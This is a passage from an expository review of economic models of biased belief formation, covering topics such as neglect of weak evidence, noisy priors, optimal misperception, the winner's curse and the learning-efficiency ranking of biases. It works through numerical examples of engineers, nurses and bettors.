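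With more than two theories, an agent may see patterns where there are none. Suppose each observation is a series of six ones and zeros, and the agent considers three theories, in which each digit repeats the previous one with probability 2/3, 1/3 or 1/2. In the last theory, the digits are independent. Compte measures the strength of a series by how many times more likely it is under the best-fitting theory than under the next best. If the digits are independent, series with two or three changes of digit are the most common, but they fit one of the pattern theories slightly better than independence, with a strength of 1.05. No series of six fits independence best, so the agent sees only evidence for patterns. With ten digits, independence fits best about half the time, but only with a strength of 1.2, while the most regular series fit a pattern theory best with a strength of 13.

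### Grouping the evidence

People can also lose evidence by lumping different observations together, which Compte calls pooling. In the lunar example, the nurse treats all days within capacity alike. If the nurse instead noticed the number of births, a full-moon day with five births would count against a lunar effect with a strength of 2.6. With the threshold still at 1.5, the nurse would process full-moon days with eight births or fewer and those with fourteen or more. About 63% of these days would favour an effect if there were one, and 71% would count against it if there were none, so the problem would be regular.

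Compte suggests two reasons why nurses might not notice quiet days. Scheduled deliveries may hide a low number of spontaneous ones, and people tend to look for explanations only when something unusual happens. A nurse who thinks of the moon only on busy days groups all other days together, whether or not the moon was full. A day within capacity then counts against a lunar effect with a strength of only 1.003. A Bayesian who understood this selection could still learn from such days, but the nurse ignores them.

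Processing signals in batches has the opposite effect. By the law of large numbers, a large enough batch is almost always strong evidence for the true state, so any problem can be made regular by using large enough batches. For example, a nurse could record for a year which full-moon days were over capacity and only then decide which theory the record favours. In about nine years out of ten, the record would favour the correct theory, whether or not the moon had an effect, and a typical year's record would be far above the threshold. But the nurse must weigh each batch correctly, or at least without systematic bias, which is harder than judging one day.

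Small batches are less reliable. These are the shares of batches that favour the true theory when the agent processes every batch and compares coins that land tails 70% and 80% of the time:

| Tosses in a batch | Right if tails are 70% | Right if tails are 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 80% |
| 2 | 51% | 64% |
| 4 | 76% | 41% |
| 5 | 47% | 74% |
| 10 | 62% | 68% |
| 100 | 89% | 87% |

The problem is barely regular with batches of two, and it becomes irregular again with batches of four or five. So someone who updates less often is guaranteed to be less biased only when the batches are fairly large.

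### Why more evidence and more memory can hurt

In irregular problems, an agent with an untuned rule can do worse as it receives more signals. For the engineer with d = 3 and p22 = 0.3, welfare is 0.281 after two processed results, 0.268 after four and 0.239 in the long run. In the regular problem with p22 = 0.7, welfare rises from 0.401 to 0.439 and then to 0.468. In both problems, more results bring the engineer's mental state closer to what the process typically produces, but in the irregular problem that state is typically high whether the machine is sound or faulty. In the model, an experienced nurse can therefore be more convinced of the lunar effect than a new one.

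Extra mental states have similar effects. The next table keeps d at 3 and assumes endless results.

| Mental states | Welfare, p22 = 0.7 | Welfare, p22 = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.418 | 0.266 |
| 5 | 0.468 | 0.239 |
| 7 | 0.488 | 0.220 |

A longer ladder makes the agent more likely to end up on the side that most signals favour, which helps if most signals favour the truth. A constrained Bayesian can usually benefit from the extra states, but an agent with an untuned rule may be better off without them, even if memory requires no resources.

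Compte points out that an agent who moves from five mental states to seven could lower d from 3 to 3^(2/3), or about 2.1, to keep the odds in the top state at 9. This stops the agent from becoming more extreme, but it does not help the engineer at γ = 0.6, who would still run the machine in mental state 1 because 2.1 is above 1.5.

### Caution when the stakes are uneven

In the standard theory of Ramsey and Savage, an agent's beliefs do not depend on what is at stake. But Compte finds that an agent with an untuned rule may need to trust its memory less when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. The engineer's welfare with d = 3 shows why.

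| γ | Prior-only rule | Untuned rule, p22 = 0.7 | Untuned rule, p22 = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.468 | 0.278 |
| 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.468 | 0.239 |
| 0.7 | 0.350 | 0.468 | 0.201 |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.467 | 0.243 |

At γ = 0.5, the prior favors neither action, so an engineer has little to lose by wrongly following the memory, and in this case even gains. As γ rises, repairing becomes a better default, so the memory helps less in the regular problem and does more harm in the irregular one.

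Suppose the engineer meets two regular problems for every irregular one. At γ = 0.6, d = 3 is as good as any other value. At γ = 0.7, the engineer should lower d below 2.33 to run the machine only in the top mental state. At γ = 0.8, d should be below 2, so that the engineer always repairs.

This need for caution comes partly from the form of the rule. If the mix of problems does not depend on the stakes, neither does the best belief in each mental state, averaged over that mix. In this example, the correct average odds are 1.66 in mental state 1 and 3.64 in mental state 2. No single d gives both figures, so the best d can depend on which mental state determines the action. But an engineer who set d at 1.8 would get the best actions at γ = 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 without adjusting it.

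### Other explanations of the same beliefs

Confirmation bias could also keep someone believing in lunar effects. Compte and Postlewaite point out that this bias can preserve any initial belief, while ignoring weak evidence favours only the theory that has strong evidence for it. In their model, people may come to believe falsely that they have extrasensory perception, but someone who has it would not come to believe they lack it.

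Comparing believers and sceptics who watched the same ward could help show whether confirmation bias or the neglect of weak evidence is the cause. If it is confirmation bias, each group should become surer of its own view. If it is the neglect of weak evidence, both groups should move towards believing in the effect, although a sceptic may not move far enough to accept it. For example, with d = 3, a nurse who starts with odds of 1 to 20 in favour of the effect ends with odds of 9 to 20, so she still thinks the effect is unlikely.

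Compte and Postlewaite also ask how confirmation bias could survive evolution, whereas the bias in their own model comes from a rule that is good on average. This objection is weaker, because the agents in Andrea Wilson's model and in Jehiel and Steiner's show a form of confirmation bias while making the best use of a small memory.

Illusory correlation, a term the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman coined in 1967, offers another explanation. In their experiment, people saw pairs of words and later overestimated how often natural pairs such as "lion" and "tiger" had appeared. Because the moon affects the tides, a link with births may also seem natural, and people may remember the days that fit it. To separate this from Compte's explanation, an experimenter could replace the full moon with something equally rare that nobody associates with births, such as dates divisible by ten. If people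 tested for a link between those dates and births and still came to believe in one falsely, natural association could not be the reason.

Some authors argue instead that false beliefs persist because people lose little by holding them. If miraculous water might cure an illness and costs almost nothing, drinking it is a good bet even at very low odds. Compte replies that a Bayesian who saw enough evidence would still reach the correct belief, however small the loss from being wrong. Increasing what people lose by acting on the belief would not distinguish the two explanations, since both allow people to become more cautious. Changing how people record the evidence would be more informative. A nurse who keeps a yearly record should give up the belief if it comes from ignoring weak signals, even though the nurse still loses as little by holding it.

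These explanations can apply together. Compte suggests that confirmation bias is easier to sustain in problems where one theory regularly produces striking evidence. The same may be true of beliefs that people keep for comfort.

### Acting as if the memory were balanced

Compte also describes the untuned agent as one who believes its memory is balanced, so that Λ is 1. This belief is reasonable on average if the agent's problems lean towards state 1 about as often as towards state 2, but it can be badly wrong in a particular problem. In this sense, the agent behaves as if it had a misspecified model of its own memory. But it reads the signals correctly, and its d is set by what works best across problems, not by Bayesian updating on a wrong prior.

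The engineer with p22 = 0.3 and γ = 0.6 shows how much this assumption matters. The correct values are d = 1.71 and Λ = 0.44. An engineer who used the correct d but left out Λ would still run the machine in mental states 1 and 2 and earn 0.239. One who kept d at 3 but included Λ would run it only in the top state and earn 0.276. The engineer needs both corrections to match the 0.300 that the prior-only rule earns without any tests.

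## Can a bias offset noise in priors, perceptions or choices?

So far the engineer has usually known the exact prior odds, read the strength of each test correctly and acted as intended. Real agents may get these things right only on average. Random errors can make it worthwhile to distort a belief, but the best distortion depends on when the error occurs. An agent should discount a number that already contains an error, but may need to exaggerate one that an error will change later.

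### Discounting a noisy prior

In Compte's general model, the agent perceives prior odds of ηρ, where ρ is the true odds and η is a random factor. The Bayesian formula for the ladder, ρ × Λ × d^s, is no longer optimal because the agent has to use ηρ instead of ρ. Compte finds that the memory still helps about as much as before in most problems, but in a few, an agent who uses the formula does slightly worse than one who ignores the memory and follows the noisy prior.

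For example, suppose the true odds are 1 and the natural logarithm of η is normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. In the regular problem with p11 = 0.8, p22 = 0.7 and γ = 0.6, the formula raises the engineer's welfare from 0.279 with the noisy prior alone to 0.467. If p22 is instead 0.4 and γ is 0.8, the engineer should always repair the machine, because the correct odds are at most 1.96, at the top of the ladder, and the threshold Γ is 4. An engineer who follows the noisy prior runs the machine only if η exceeds 4, which happens about 0.28% of the time. With the formula, an engineer at the top runs it whenever η exceeds about 2, which happens 7.6% of the time. The formula therefore lowers welfare from 0.399 to 0.394.

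The true odds are the same in all of Compte's problems, so differences in the perceived prior are pure noise. An agent who knew this would replace the perceived prior with its long-run average. If the true odds vary, the perceived prior contains some information, and the agent should give it partial weight.

A Gaussian example shows how much. Suppose half of all machines are sound, but the engineer knows something about each machine's history. The log of the true prior odds is normal with variance 1, and its mean is 1/2 among sound machines and −1/2 among faulty ones. (With these means, the odds are accurate: of the machines with true odds of 4, four in five are sound.) The engineer perceives the log odds with an added normal error of variance σ². Perceived log odds x are then normal with variance 1 + σ² and the same two means, and dividing one density by the other gives

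correct log odds = x / (1 + σ²)

If σ² is 1, the engineer should halve the perceived log odds, which means taking the square root of the perceived odds, so perceived odds of 4 should count as 2. Suppose γ is 0.6 and a test that is right 70% of the time favours state 2. An engineer who uses the perceived prior odds unchanged then has odds of 1.71 and runs the machine, while one who discounts them has odds of 0.86 and repairs it. The next table gives average welfare over all machines, with one such test per machine.

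| Variance of the error | Correct weight on perceived log odds | Welfare, prior at face value | Welfare, prior discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.356 | 0.364 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.333 | 0.356 |

An engineer who ignored the machine's history and followed the test would have welfare of 0.350. So when the error is large, applying Bayes' rule to the perceived prior is worse than knowing nothing about the history.

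An observer who knows the true odds would think the discounting engineer was showing base-rate neglect, which means giving prior probabilities too little weight. For example, when a machine's true odds are 4, the engineer typically reasons as if they were 2. If most machines were sound, the engineer should shrink the perceived odds towards the overall odds instead of towards 1.

### Misjudging the strength of evidence

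Agents may also see which state a signal favours but misjudge its strength. Suppose half of the engineer's tests are right 90% of the time and half are right 70% of the time, and the engineer mistakes one kind for the other in a quarter of cases. Results that seem to come from a 90% test are then right only 85% of the time, because some come from 70% tests, and results that seem to come from a 70% test are right 75% of the time. The engineer should therefore use a strength of 5.67 instead of 9 for the first group, and 3 instead of 2.33 for the second.

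The engineer should shrink both towards a typical strength, reacting less to evidence that seems strong and more to evidence that seems weak. This can change what the engineer does. At γ = 0.72, Γ is 2.57, so with even prior odds the engineer should run the machine after a favourable result that seems weak. An engineer who treats perceived strengths as accurate repairs it instead, which lowers welfare from 0.400 to 0.393.

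If log strengths and errors are roughly normal, the correct log strength is a weighted average of the perceived log strength and the typical one. With equal weights and a typical strength of 3, a perceived strength of 12 should count as 6 and a perceived strength of 1.33 as 2. Compte briefly considers an agent who multiplies the perceived strengths and raises the product to a power d. If d is 1, this is Bayes' rule applied to the perceptions. But no single power can make the corrections in the engineer's case, because a power that weakens strong evidence also weakens weak evidence.

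An observer who knows each signal's true strength would see overreaction to weak signals and underreaction to strong ones. Experimenters have looked for this pattern in people's inferences.

### Why the chosen option tends to disappoint

Noise has a similar effect when an agent compares options. Steiner and Stewart (2016) point out in *Perceiving Prospects Properly* that an agent whose perceptions are right on average still overvalues the option it chooses, since it may have chosen that option only because noise made it look good.

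Auction theorists call this effect the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates an object tends to win it, so a winner who did not allow for this pays too much. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) takes the following figures from a review of the evidence. In a 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. In other auctions, groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four earned part of the predicted profit. With more bidders, the highest estimate is likely to be further above the object's true value.

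An agent choosing alone has the same problem. Suppose it can take either a prospect or a safe payment of 0.2. The prospect's true value is standard normal, and the agent perceives it with an added standard normal error. The error averages zero but makes up half the variance of perceived values, so a prospect perceived as X is worth X/2 on average. The agent should therefore take the prospect only if it looks better than 0.4. If it takes every prospect that looks better than 0.2, it expects an average of 1.26 from those it takes but gets 0.63.

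| Safe payment | Payoff if the agent always takes it | Payoff, perceived value at face value | Payoff, perceived value halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.391 | 0.393 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 1.025 |

Halving the perceived value gains little when the safe payment is 0.2. It changes the choice only for prospects with perceived values between 0.2 and 0.4, which are few and only slightly worse than the safe payment. When the safe payment is 1, few prospects are worth taking and many that seem worth taking are overestimated, so an agent who trusts its perceptions does worse than one who always takes the safe payment.

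### Exaggerating before the error occurs

In the examples above, the agent could correct a perception after the error had occurred, but an agent that will make an error when it acts has to prepare for it in advance.

Suppose the engineer has even prior odds and one 70% test, and works out the correct odds, but a normal error with a standard deviation of 1 disturbs the log odds at the moment of choice. With γ = 0.6, the log odds after a result for state 1 are 0.85 and the threshold is 0.41, so the error makes the engineer repair the machine after a third of such results. Welfare falls from 0.35 to 0.318. If the engineer is overconfident and cubes the likelihood ratio before acting, the log odds become 2.54, the error seldom changes the choice, and welfare rises to 0.349.

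Exaggeration does little harm here because the stakes are fixed. At γ = 0.8, an exaggerating engineer runs machines that should be repaired, as an earlier example showed. An agent who forms a belief before knowing the stakes must therefore choose a distortion that works well on average.

Gossner and Steiner (2018), in *On the Cost of Misperception*, study this problem. An agent learns the true probability p of state 1 and stores a number m. Later it recalls q, which is m plus a random error, learns the payoffs of the available actions, and takes the action that would be best if q were correct. If v(p) is the average payoff of an agent who recalls p correctly, the average loss from believing q instead is

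L(p, q) = ∫ v″(s)(s − p) ds, taken from p to q

where v″ is the second derivative of v. For a single choice, v consists of straight lines that meet at the probabilities where the best action changes. Over many choices, v″(s) measures how often two actions are tied at probability s, and how sharply their payoffs diverge on either side of the tie. A mistaken belief matters only if there is a tie between p and q, since otherwise the agent takes the same action. The loss is larger the further the tie is from p.

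If ties are equally common and equally sharp at all probabilities, v″ is constant and the agent should store the true probability. Otherwise, it should bias its memory away from the side where errors do more harm. Gossner and Steiner prove that when v″ falls as the probability rises, the best number to store is above p, provided the error is symmetric and p is not too close to 0 or 1.

They use this result to explain the illusion of control, people's tendency to overestimate their influence on what happens to them. An earlier paper, *Optimal Illusion of Control and Related Perception Biases* (Gossner and Steiner, 2016), describes an agent who chooses between projects but is unsure of its talent. A project's payoff is its benefit multiplied by the agent's talent, minus a cost. Payoffs differ more between projects for a talented agent, so near-ties are rarer. Overestimating the probability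 of being talented therefore changes the choice less often than underestimating it by the same amount.

For example, suppose there are two projects with standard normal benefits and costs, talent is either 1 or 3, and the probability of high talent is 0.5. When the agent recalls the stored number, an error adds or subtracts 0.2 with equal probability. If the agent stores 0.5, the average loss is 0.0043. The best number to store is about 0.59, which reduces the loss to 0.0035.

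The same reasoning can justify exaggerating a first impression. In another of Gossner and Steiner's examples, an employer compares two candidates on two tests. The employer sees the difference on the second test clearly but remembers the difference on the first imperfectly. If the second difference is usually small, an error that shrinks the first difference towards zero is more likely to reverse the decision than one that enlarges it. The employer should therefore store the first difference in memory as larger than it was. If the employer remembered the first difference perfectly but misperceived the second, they should exaggerate the second instead.

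### Why the best bias can favour rare events

Steiner and Stewart apply this kind of reasoning to small probabilities. People often act as if rare events were more likely than they are. This bias is central to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of risky choice. Steiner and Stewart show that it can be the best correction for noise.

In the model, an agent chooses between a lottery and a safe payment. The lottery pays one amount in state 1 and another in state 2, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The agent knows both amounts but misperceives the probability of state 1. If the safe payment is high, a lottery that seems better than it usually has a large prize in the likelier state. When state 1 is unlikely, underestimating its probability makes such a lottery look even better. The agent therefore often takes lotteries for which it has underestimated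 the probability of the unlikely state, and giving unlikely states extra weight corrects for this.

The result depends on one option being a safe payment. Gossner and Steiner find the opposite bias when the agent chooses between two lotteries whose prizes all depend on the same state. The next table shows the loss from misperceiving a probability of 0.2, calculated with their formulas.

| Choice | Loss if the agent believes 0.1 | Loss if the agent believes 0.3 |
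|---|---|---|
| A lottery or a safe payment of 2 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 |
| One of two lotteries | 0.0042 | 0.0059 |

A lottery's expected value varies least when the two states are equally likely, because a good prize in one state often offsets a bad one in the other. When the alternative is a safe payment of 2, lotteries at this middle probability are rarely good enough to match it, so errors towards the middle do less harm. When the choice is between two lotteries, their values are most often close at the middle, so errors towards it do more harm. The agent should then underweight the rare event and be too sure of the likelier one. A bias that helps with insurance or investment decisions that include a safe option could therefore be harmful when every option depends on the same uncertain event.

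### Good perception and a coarse model

Overweighting rare events can also arise as a side effect of efficient perception, without improving the final choice. *Risk Perception* (Netzer, Robson and colleagues, 2024) models an agent who knows a lottery's probabilities but perceives its payoffs through many noisy impressions. An encoding function turns each payoff into an impression, and the agent may sample some outcomes more often than their probabilities warrant. The agent then infers the payoffs from the impressions.

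If the agent knows which impressions belong to which outcome, it can average them separately, undo the encoding and weight each payoff by its true probability. With enough impressions, it chooses correctly regardless of how it encoded the payoffs and sampled the outcomes. But an agent that groups several outcomes together and treats their payoffs as equal averages the encoded impressions across the group. Its estimate of the lottery then depends on the encoding function and on how often it sampled each outcome, and more impressions won't remove the resulting bias.

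Netzer and colleagues illustrate this with baggage insurance. Suppose a traveller's wealth is 100 if a bag arrives intact, 64 if it arrives damaged and 4 if the airline loses it, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The expected loss is 13.2, so a risk-neutral traveller should pay at most that much for insurance. If the encoding function is the square root, the traveller's impressions are centred on 10, 8 and 2.

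| Outcomes the traveller distinguishes | How often the traveller samples them | Highest price the traveller will pay |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, damaged, lost | Any frequencies | 13.2 |
| Intact, not intact | Damaged and lost equally often | 15.0 |
| Intact, not intact | Lost three times as often as damaged | 17.6 |
| None | In proportion to the probabilities | 19.0 |

In the second row, the traveller averages 8 and 2 to get 5, which corresponds to wealth of 25. The true average wealth when a bag doesn't arrive intact is 34. An advertisement that makes the traveller think more about lost bags raises the price further, but it would have no effect on a traveller who distinguished all three outcomes.

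The encoding and sampling may still be efficient. Netzer and colleagues show that an agent that interprets its impressions correctly should encode typical payoffs precisely and extreme ones coarsely, and should sample rare outcomes more often than they occur. Precision is useful mainly when a lottery and a safe payment are close in value. An extreme payoff in a likely state usually makes the choice obvious, so when the choice is close, extreme payoffs tend to be in unlikely states. The agent encodes these payoffs coarsely and compensates by sampling them more often.

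In this account, overweighting rare events is a mistake that occurs when an agent with efficient perception uses too coarse a model of the risk. It does not correct for anything when the agent chooses. Evidence that people overweight rare events therefore does not by itself show that doing so benefits them.

For an agent who distinguishes all the outcomes, the bias disappears only if impressions are plentiful. *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making* (2022) points out that when noise affects each feature of an option separately, choices may depend on more than expected values, even if the agent interprets its perceptions optimally.

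### The objection that these rules are Bayesian

Some of these biases follow from Bayes' rule once the agent accounts for the noise. The engineer's discounted prior is the correct posterior given the perceived odds, and X/2 is the correct expected value of a prospect that seems to be worth X. As with the coarse memory in Compte's Proposition 1, no way of using a noisy perception can beat an agent who knows how the noise arises and calculates the posterior from that perception. The discounted prior beats only an agent who puts a noisy number into Bayes' formula as if it were exact.

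One reply is that an agent can use a good correction without representing the noise or calculating a posterior. Trial and error or evolution might lead it to a habit such as giving prior information half weight. The weight need not be exact to help. In the Gaussian example with an error variance of 1, welfare is 0.359 with a weight of one quarter, 0.364 with one half and 0.361 with three quarters, compared with 0.356 when the prior information is taken at face value. But a fixed habit can do harm if the engineer learns the true prior odds. Still giving them a weight of one quarter would reduce welfare from 0.378 to 0.358.

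This reply explains how people could come to use such rules, but it doesn't change the mathematical point. An agent who halves a perception out of habit takes the same actions and has the same welfare as one who calculates the same posterior, so the labels "biased" and "Bayesian" describe only how the two agents reach their beliefs.

Selective attention to evidence raises the same issue. Vaccari (2024), in *Belief patterns with information processing*, gives an example in which two people bet on whether state A or state B is true and win 1 if they are right. One gives A a probability of 0.7, the other 0.3. Both see a free signal that is right 60% of the time, and each can pay 0.1 to examine a second signal that is right 80% of the time. Suppose the free signal favours A and the second signal favours B.

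After the free signal, the first person gives A a probability of 0.78. Examining the other signal would raise the chance of winning the bet only to 0.80, so it is not worth the price. The second person now gives A a probability of 0.39 and so expects to win with probability 0.61, which the other signal would raise to 0.80. This person pays, sees the evidence for B and lowers the probability of A to 0.14. Both had access to the same evidence, but their beliefs have moved further apart. The first person has become surer of A, although the two signals together favour B.

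Both people follow Bayes' rule exactly, although an observer who overlooked the cost would see confirmation bias and polarisation. By the first person's own probabilities, the expected payoff is 0.78 without paying for further evidence and 0.70 after paying. If the free signal had favoured B, the first person would have paid and the second would not, so each examines further evidence only when the free signal conflicts with their initial view. Vaccari's example shows that reading evidence in a way that looks biased can give a higher expected payoff than reading all of it, but it gives no reason to depart from Bayes' rule for the evidence a person has read.

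The objection is weaker when the error comes after the agent has formed its belief. An engineer who cubes the likelihood ratio to guard against later mistakes holds odds of 12.70 after a favourable result, which nothing the engineer knows would justify as the correct odds. A designer who knew about the mistakes could recommend this exaggeration using ordinary expected-utility calculations, so the plan as a whole is rational. The belief is still false, but an engineer who holds it earns more than one who holds the correct belief and makes the same mistakes.

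Gossner and Steiner's agent is similar in treating the recalled number as accurate. They also consider an agent who remembers only whether the true probability was above or below a chosen cutoff, but who interprets this memory correctly. Suppose all probabilities of high talent are equally likely, and the agent chooses between two projects as before. The best cutoff is then about 0.4. Six in ten agents end up with a belief of 0.7 and the rest with 0.2, so a majority think they are probably talented. The average belief is still 0.5, as it must be for Bayesians. Correct use of a limited memory therefore cannot fully explain why a population's beliefs are too high on average.

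An adviser who corrected the exaggerating engineer's odds but not the later mistakes would do harm. Gossner and Steiner note that an outsider can still help if the environment has changed since the bias developed, or if the outsider knows more about the particular decision. At γ = 0.8, for instance, the adviser could tell the engineer to repair the machine.

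## Which biases cost least when signals keep arriving, and can a misspecified learner win?

A bias such as overconfidence makes an agent misread the same signal in the same way each time it arrives, whereas the errors in a noisy prior or a noisy choice are random. Frick and colleagues compare such biases in an agent who has the correct prior, a perfect memory and no errors in acting. They rank one bias as less harmful than another only if it gives at least as much welfare in every decision problem. No bias beats the full Bayesian under these conditions. But the ranking after many signals can reverse the ranking after one, and a misspecified agent can beat a Bayesian who is unsure how the signals arise.

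### Biases after one signal

Suppose 80% of sound machines and 20% of faulty ones pass a test. The likelihood ratio is 4 for a pass and 1/4 for a fail. If two engineers misread these ratios, the first engineer's bias is no more harmful than the second's if, for each test result, the first engineer's ratio lies between the correct ratio and the second engineer's.

With two actions, the first engineer makes a mistake only if the threshold Γ lies between the correct odds and that engineer's own odds. Γ then also lies between the correct odds and the second engineer's, so the second engineer makes the same mistake. Frick and colleagues extend this proof to any number of actions. They also prove a converse, that if the first agent reads even one signal worse than the second in this sense, the first agent does worse in some decision problem. The converse requires that, for any two signals, some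 dividing line has the correct odds and both agents' odds after one signal above it, and all three after the other signal below it.

For example, an engineer who raises the ratio to the power 1.1 after a pass but reads a fail correctly has ratios of 4.59 and 0.25. Another engineer cubes both ratios and gets 64 and 0.016. After one test, the first engineer is never worse off than the second. If γ is 0.9 and the prior odds are even, Γ is 9, and only the second engineer runs the machine after a pass. The second engineer's welfare is 0.40. The first always repairs and has welfare of 0.45, the same as a full Bayesian.

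### How quickly mistakes disappear

If a bias is mild enough, an agent who keeps receiving signals still learns the state eventually. Two such agents have the same welfare in the limit and differ only in how quickly their mistakes become rare. Frick and colleagues measure this speed by how improbable it is that the signals leave the agent unable to tell the states apart.

An unbiased engineer adds ln 4 to the log odds for each pass and subtracts ln 4 for each fail. With even prior odds, the engineer is therefore undecided when a machine has passed exactly half its tests. A sound machine should pass 80%, so the engineer mistakes it for a faulty one only after an unusually bad run. The standard measure of how unusual a share x is, when the expected share is p, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

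D(x, p) = x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln[(1 − x)/(1 − p)]

D(x, p) is zero when x equals p and grows as x moves away from p. By Sanov's theorem, the probability that n tests give a share at least as far from p as x, on the same side, falls roughly like e^(−nD(x, p)), ignoring factors that change more slowly with n. The theorem also covers signals with more than two values. Many combinations of frequencies could then mislead the agent, and the most likely one determines how fast the probability of being misled falls.

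The learning efficiency index is this rate in the state where it is lower. For the unbiased engineer, D(0.5, 0.8) is 0.223, and by symmetry it is the same for a faulty machine. Frick and colleagues prove that if two biased agents both eventually learn the state, the one with the higher index has higher welfare, given enough signals, in every decision problem where the best action depends on the state. The number of signals needed depends on the problem. A wrong prior can lower welfare early on, but it does not affect the index, so it does not lower the rate at which mistakes disappear.

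Now suppose an engineer gives good news twice the weight of bad news, by squaring the ratio after each pass. One pass then offsets two fails, so the engineer is undecided when a machine has passed a third of its tests. Sound machines very rarely do that badly, but faulty machines, which should pass 20%, do that well much more often. D(1/3, 0.2) is 0.049, so this engineer needs about 4.6 times as many tests as an unbiased one to reach the same exponent.

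Learning slows sharply as the imbalance grows. If good news has three times the weight of bad, the index is 0.007 and the engineer needs 30 times as many tests. At four times, the typical results from a faulty machine leave the engineer undecided, and beyond that the engineer becomes convinced that every machine is sound. Only the ratio of the two weights matters. In an experiment by Markus Mobius and colleagues, the estimated powers were 0.27 for good news and 0.17 for bad, a ratio of about 1.6, which would give an index of about 0.09 with these tests.

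### Uniform and uneven errors

If the engineer cubes every ratio, one pass still offsets one fail, so the engineer is undecided at the same share of passes as a full Bayesian and the index stays at 0.223. The same holds for any constant power. This model of over- and underreaction goes back to a 1966 paper by the psychologists Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards. Frick and colleagues prove that constant powers are the only biases with the full Bayesian's index. After enough signals, any constant power is therefore less harmful than any uneven bias, however slight.

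The next table shows the resulting losses at γ = 0.9 with even prior odds. Each loss is how far the engineer's welfare falls below 0.5, the welfare of someone who knew the state.

| Powers on passes and fails | Loss after 1 test | Loss after 5 tests | Loss after 25 tests | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (Bayes' rule) | 0.050 | 0.016 | 0.00011 | 0.223 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.100 | 0.029 | 0.00018 | 0.223 |
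| 1.1 and 1 | 0.050 | 0.016 | 0.00018 | 0.191 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.100 | 0.029 | 0.021 | 0.049 |

The slightly uneven engineer does as well as the full Bayesian at first, but after 25 tests does only as well as the cubing engineer. After 101 tests, the slightly uneven engineer's loss is about 14 times the cubing engineer's. Both losses are tiny by then because each test is so accurate. With less accurate tests, the cubing engineer would overtake the slightly uneven one while mistakes were still common.

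The first two rows have the same index but different losses. After 25 tests, the full Bayesian needs at least 14 passes to run the machine at these stakes, while the cubing engineer needs only 13. The cubing engineer is slightly too ready to act however many tests there are. Both losses shrink at the same exponential rate, and in this example the cubing engineer's loss settles at about 1.6 times the full Bayesian's when the number of tests is large and odd. Two extra tests almost make up for the cubing engineer's bias, since the loss is 0.000114 after 27 tests and the Bayesian's is 0.000111 after 25. No fixed number of extra tests would make up for an uneven bias, because the loss would shrink at a slower exponential rate.

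A learner who reads each signal more accurately therefore does not necessarily read a long sequence more accurately. Large errors on passes and fails can cancel out, while small errors that all favour one side accumulate. If a learner misreads every signal in favour of the same state, the errors cannot cancel. Frick and colleagues show that a stronger bias of this kind, such as a partisan's tilting of all news towards one party, never does better than a weaker one, however many signals arrive.

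Overconfidence about one's chances can slow learning in the same way. Suppose a person succeeds at a task 60% of the time with high ability and 40% with low ability, but believes the figures are 65% and 45%. The index falls from 0.020 to 0.005, so learning takes about four times as many attempts. If the believed figures are 70% and 50%, a person with high ability eventually concludes that their ability is low, because their actual success rate of 60% is slightly closer, by the Kullback-Leibler measure, to the 50% they expect from low ability than to the 70% they expect from high ability.

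When a bias is strong enough to lead the agent to the wrong answer, faster learning can be harmful. An engineer who gives passes ten times the weight of fails becomes convinced that a faulty machine is sound sooner than one who gives passes five times the weight, so the second engineer keeps repairing faulty machines for longer. Frick and colleagues account for this by comparing how quickly each agent reaches the right answer in one state and the wrong answer in the other.

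With more than two states, an agent may harmlessly confuse two states that call for the same action. The index then measures how unlikely the agent is to confuse states with different best actions. The ranking of two biases may therefore depend on which states share a best action.

### When the agent is unsure how signals arise

So far, each engineer has been certain of one account of the tests, true or false. A more cautious engineer might give several accounts positive probability and learn about the tests and the machine together. Economists call this engineer correctly specified if one of those accounts is true. Frick and colleagues show that a correctly specified engineer can still do worse than one who is certain of a false account.

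Suppose again that 80% of sound machines and 20% of faulty ones pass the test. A cautious engineer thinks these figures are probably right but the test might be lenient, passing 90% of sound machines and 40% of faulty ones. A second engineer is wrongly certain that the figures are 85% and 25%. Both will eventually identify a sound machine, but the cautious engineer is more likely to mistake it for a faulty one along the way.

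If a sound machine has passed only 60% of its tests, the second engineer still thinks it is sound, because 60% is nearer to 85% than to 25%. The cautious engineer can also explain the result as a faulty machine and a lenient test. That combination should produce 40% passes, which fits the result slightly better by the Kullback-Leibler measure than the 80% expected from a sound machine under the ordinary test. The next table gives the index for each engineer under the ordinary and lenient tests.

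| What the engineer considers possible | Undecided at this share of passes | Index, ordinary test | Index, lenient test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 80% and 20% (ordinary) | 50% | 0.223 | 0.020 |
| Only 85% and 25% | 57% | 0.138 | 0.057 |
| Both ordinary and lenient | 61% | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| Only 90% and 40% (lenient) | 69% | 0.035 | 0.170 |

When the test is ordinary, the engineer who is certain of the false figures learns about 1.5 times as fast as the cautious one. This holds even if the cautious engineer starts 99% sure that the test is ordinary, because the index does not depend on how the agent divides its prior among the accounts. The engineer who is certain of the truth has the highest index in both columns, as the optimality proof implies.

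Caution helps the cautious engineer if the test might really be lenient. Frick and colleagues hold the true signal probabilities fixed when they calculate welfare, so their calculation leaves out this benefit. If both kinds of test occurred as often as the cautious engineer expected, that engineer would be a full Bayesian, and no one who couldn't tell the tests apart in advance would do better on average. The misspecified engineer does better in this case because the false account happens to be close to the truth.

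Frick and colleagues also prove that a cautious agent, who considers several accounts that would each lead to the right answer on their own, learns at least as fast as an agent who is certain of the worst one. In the table, the cautious engineer's 0.092 for an ordinary test is well above the 0.035 of someone certain that the test is lenient.

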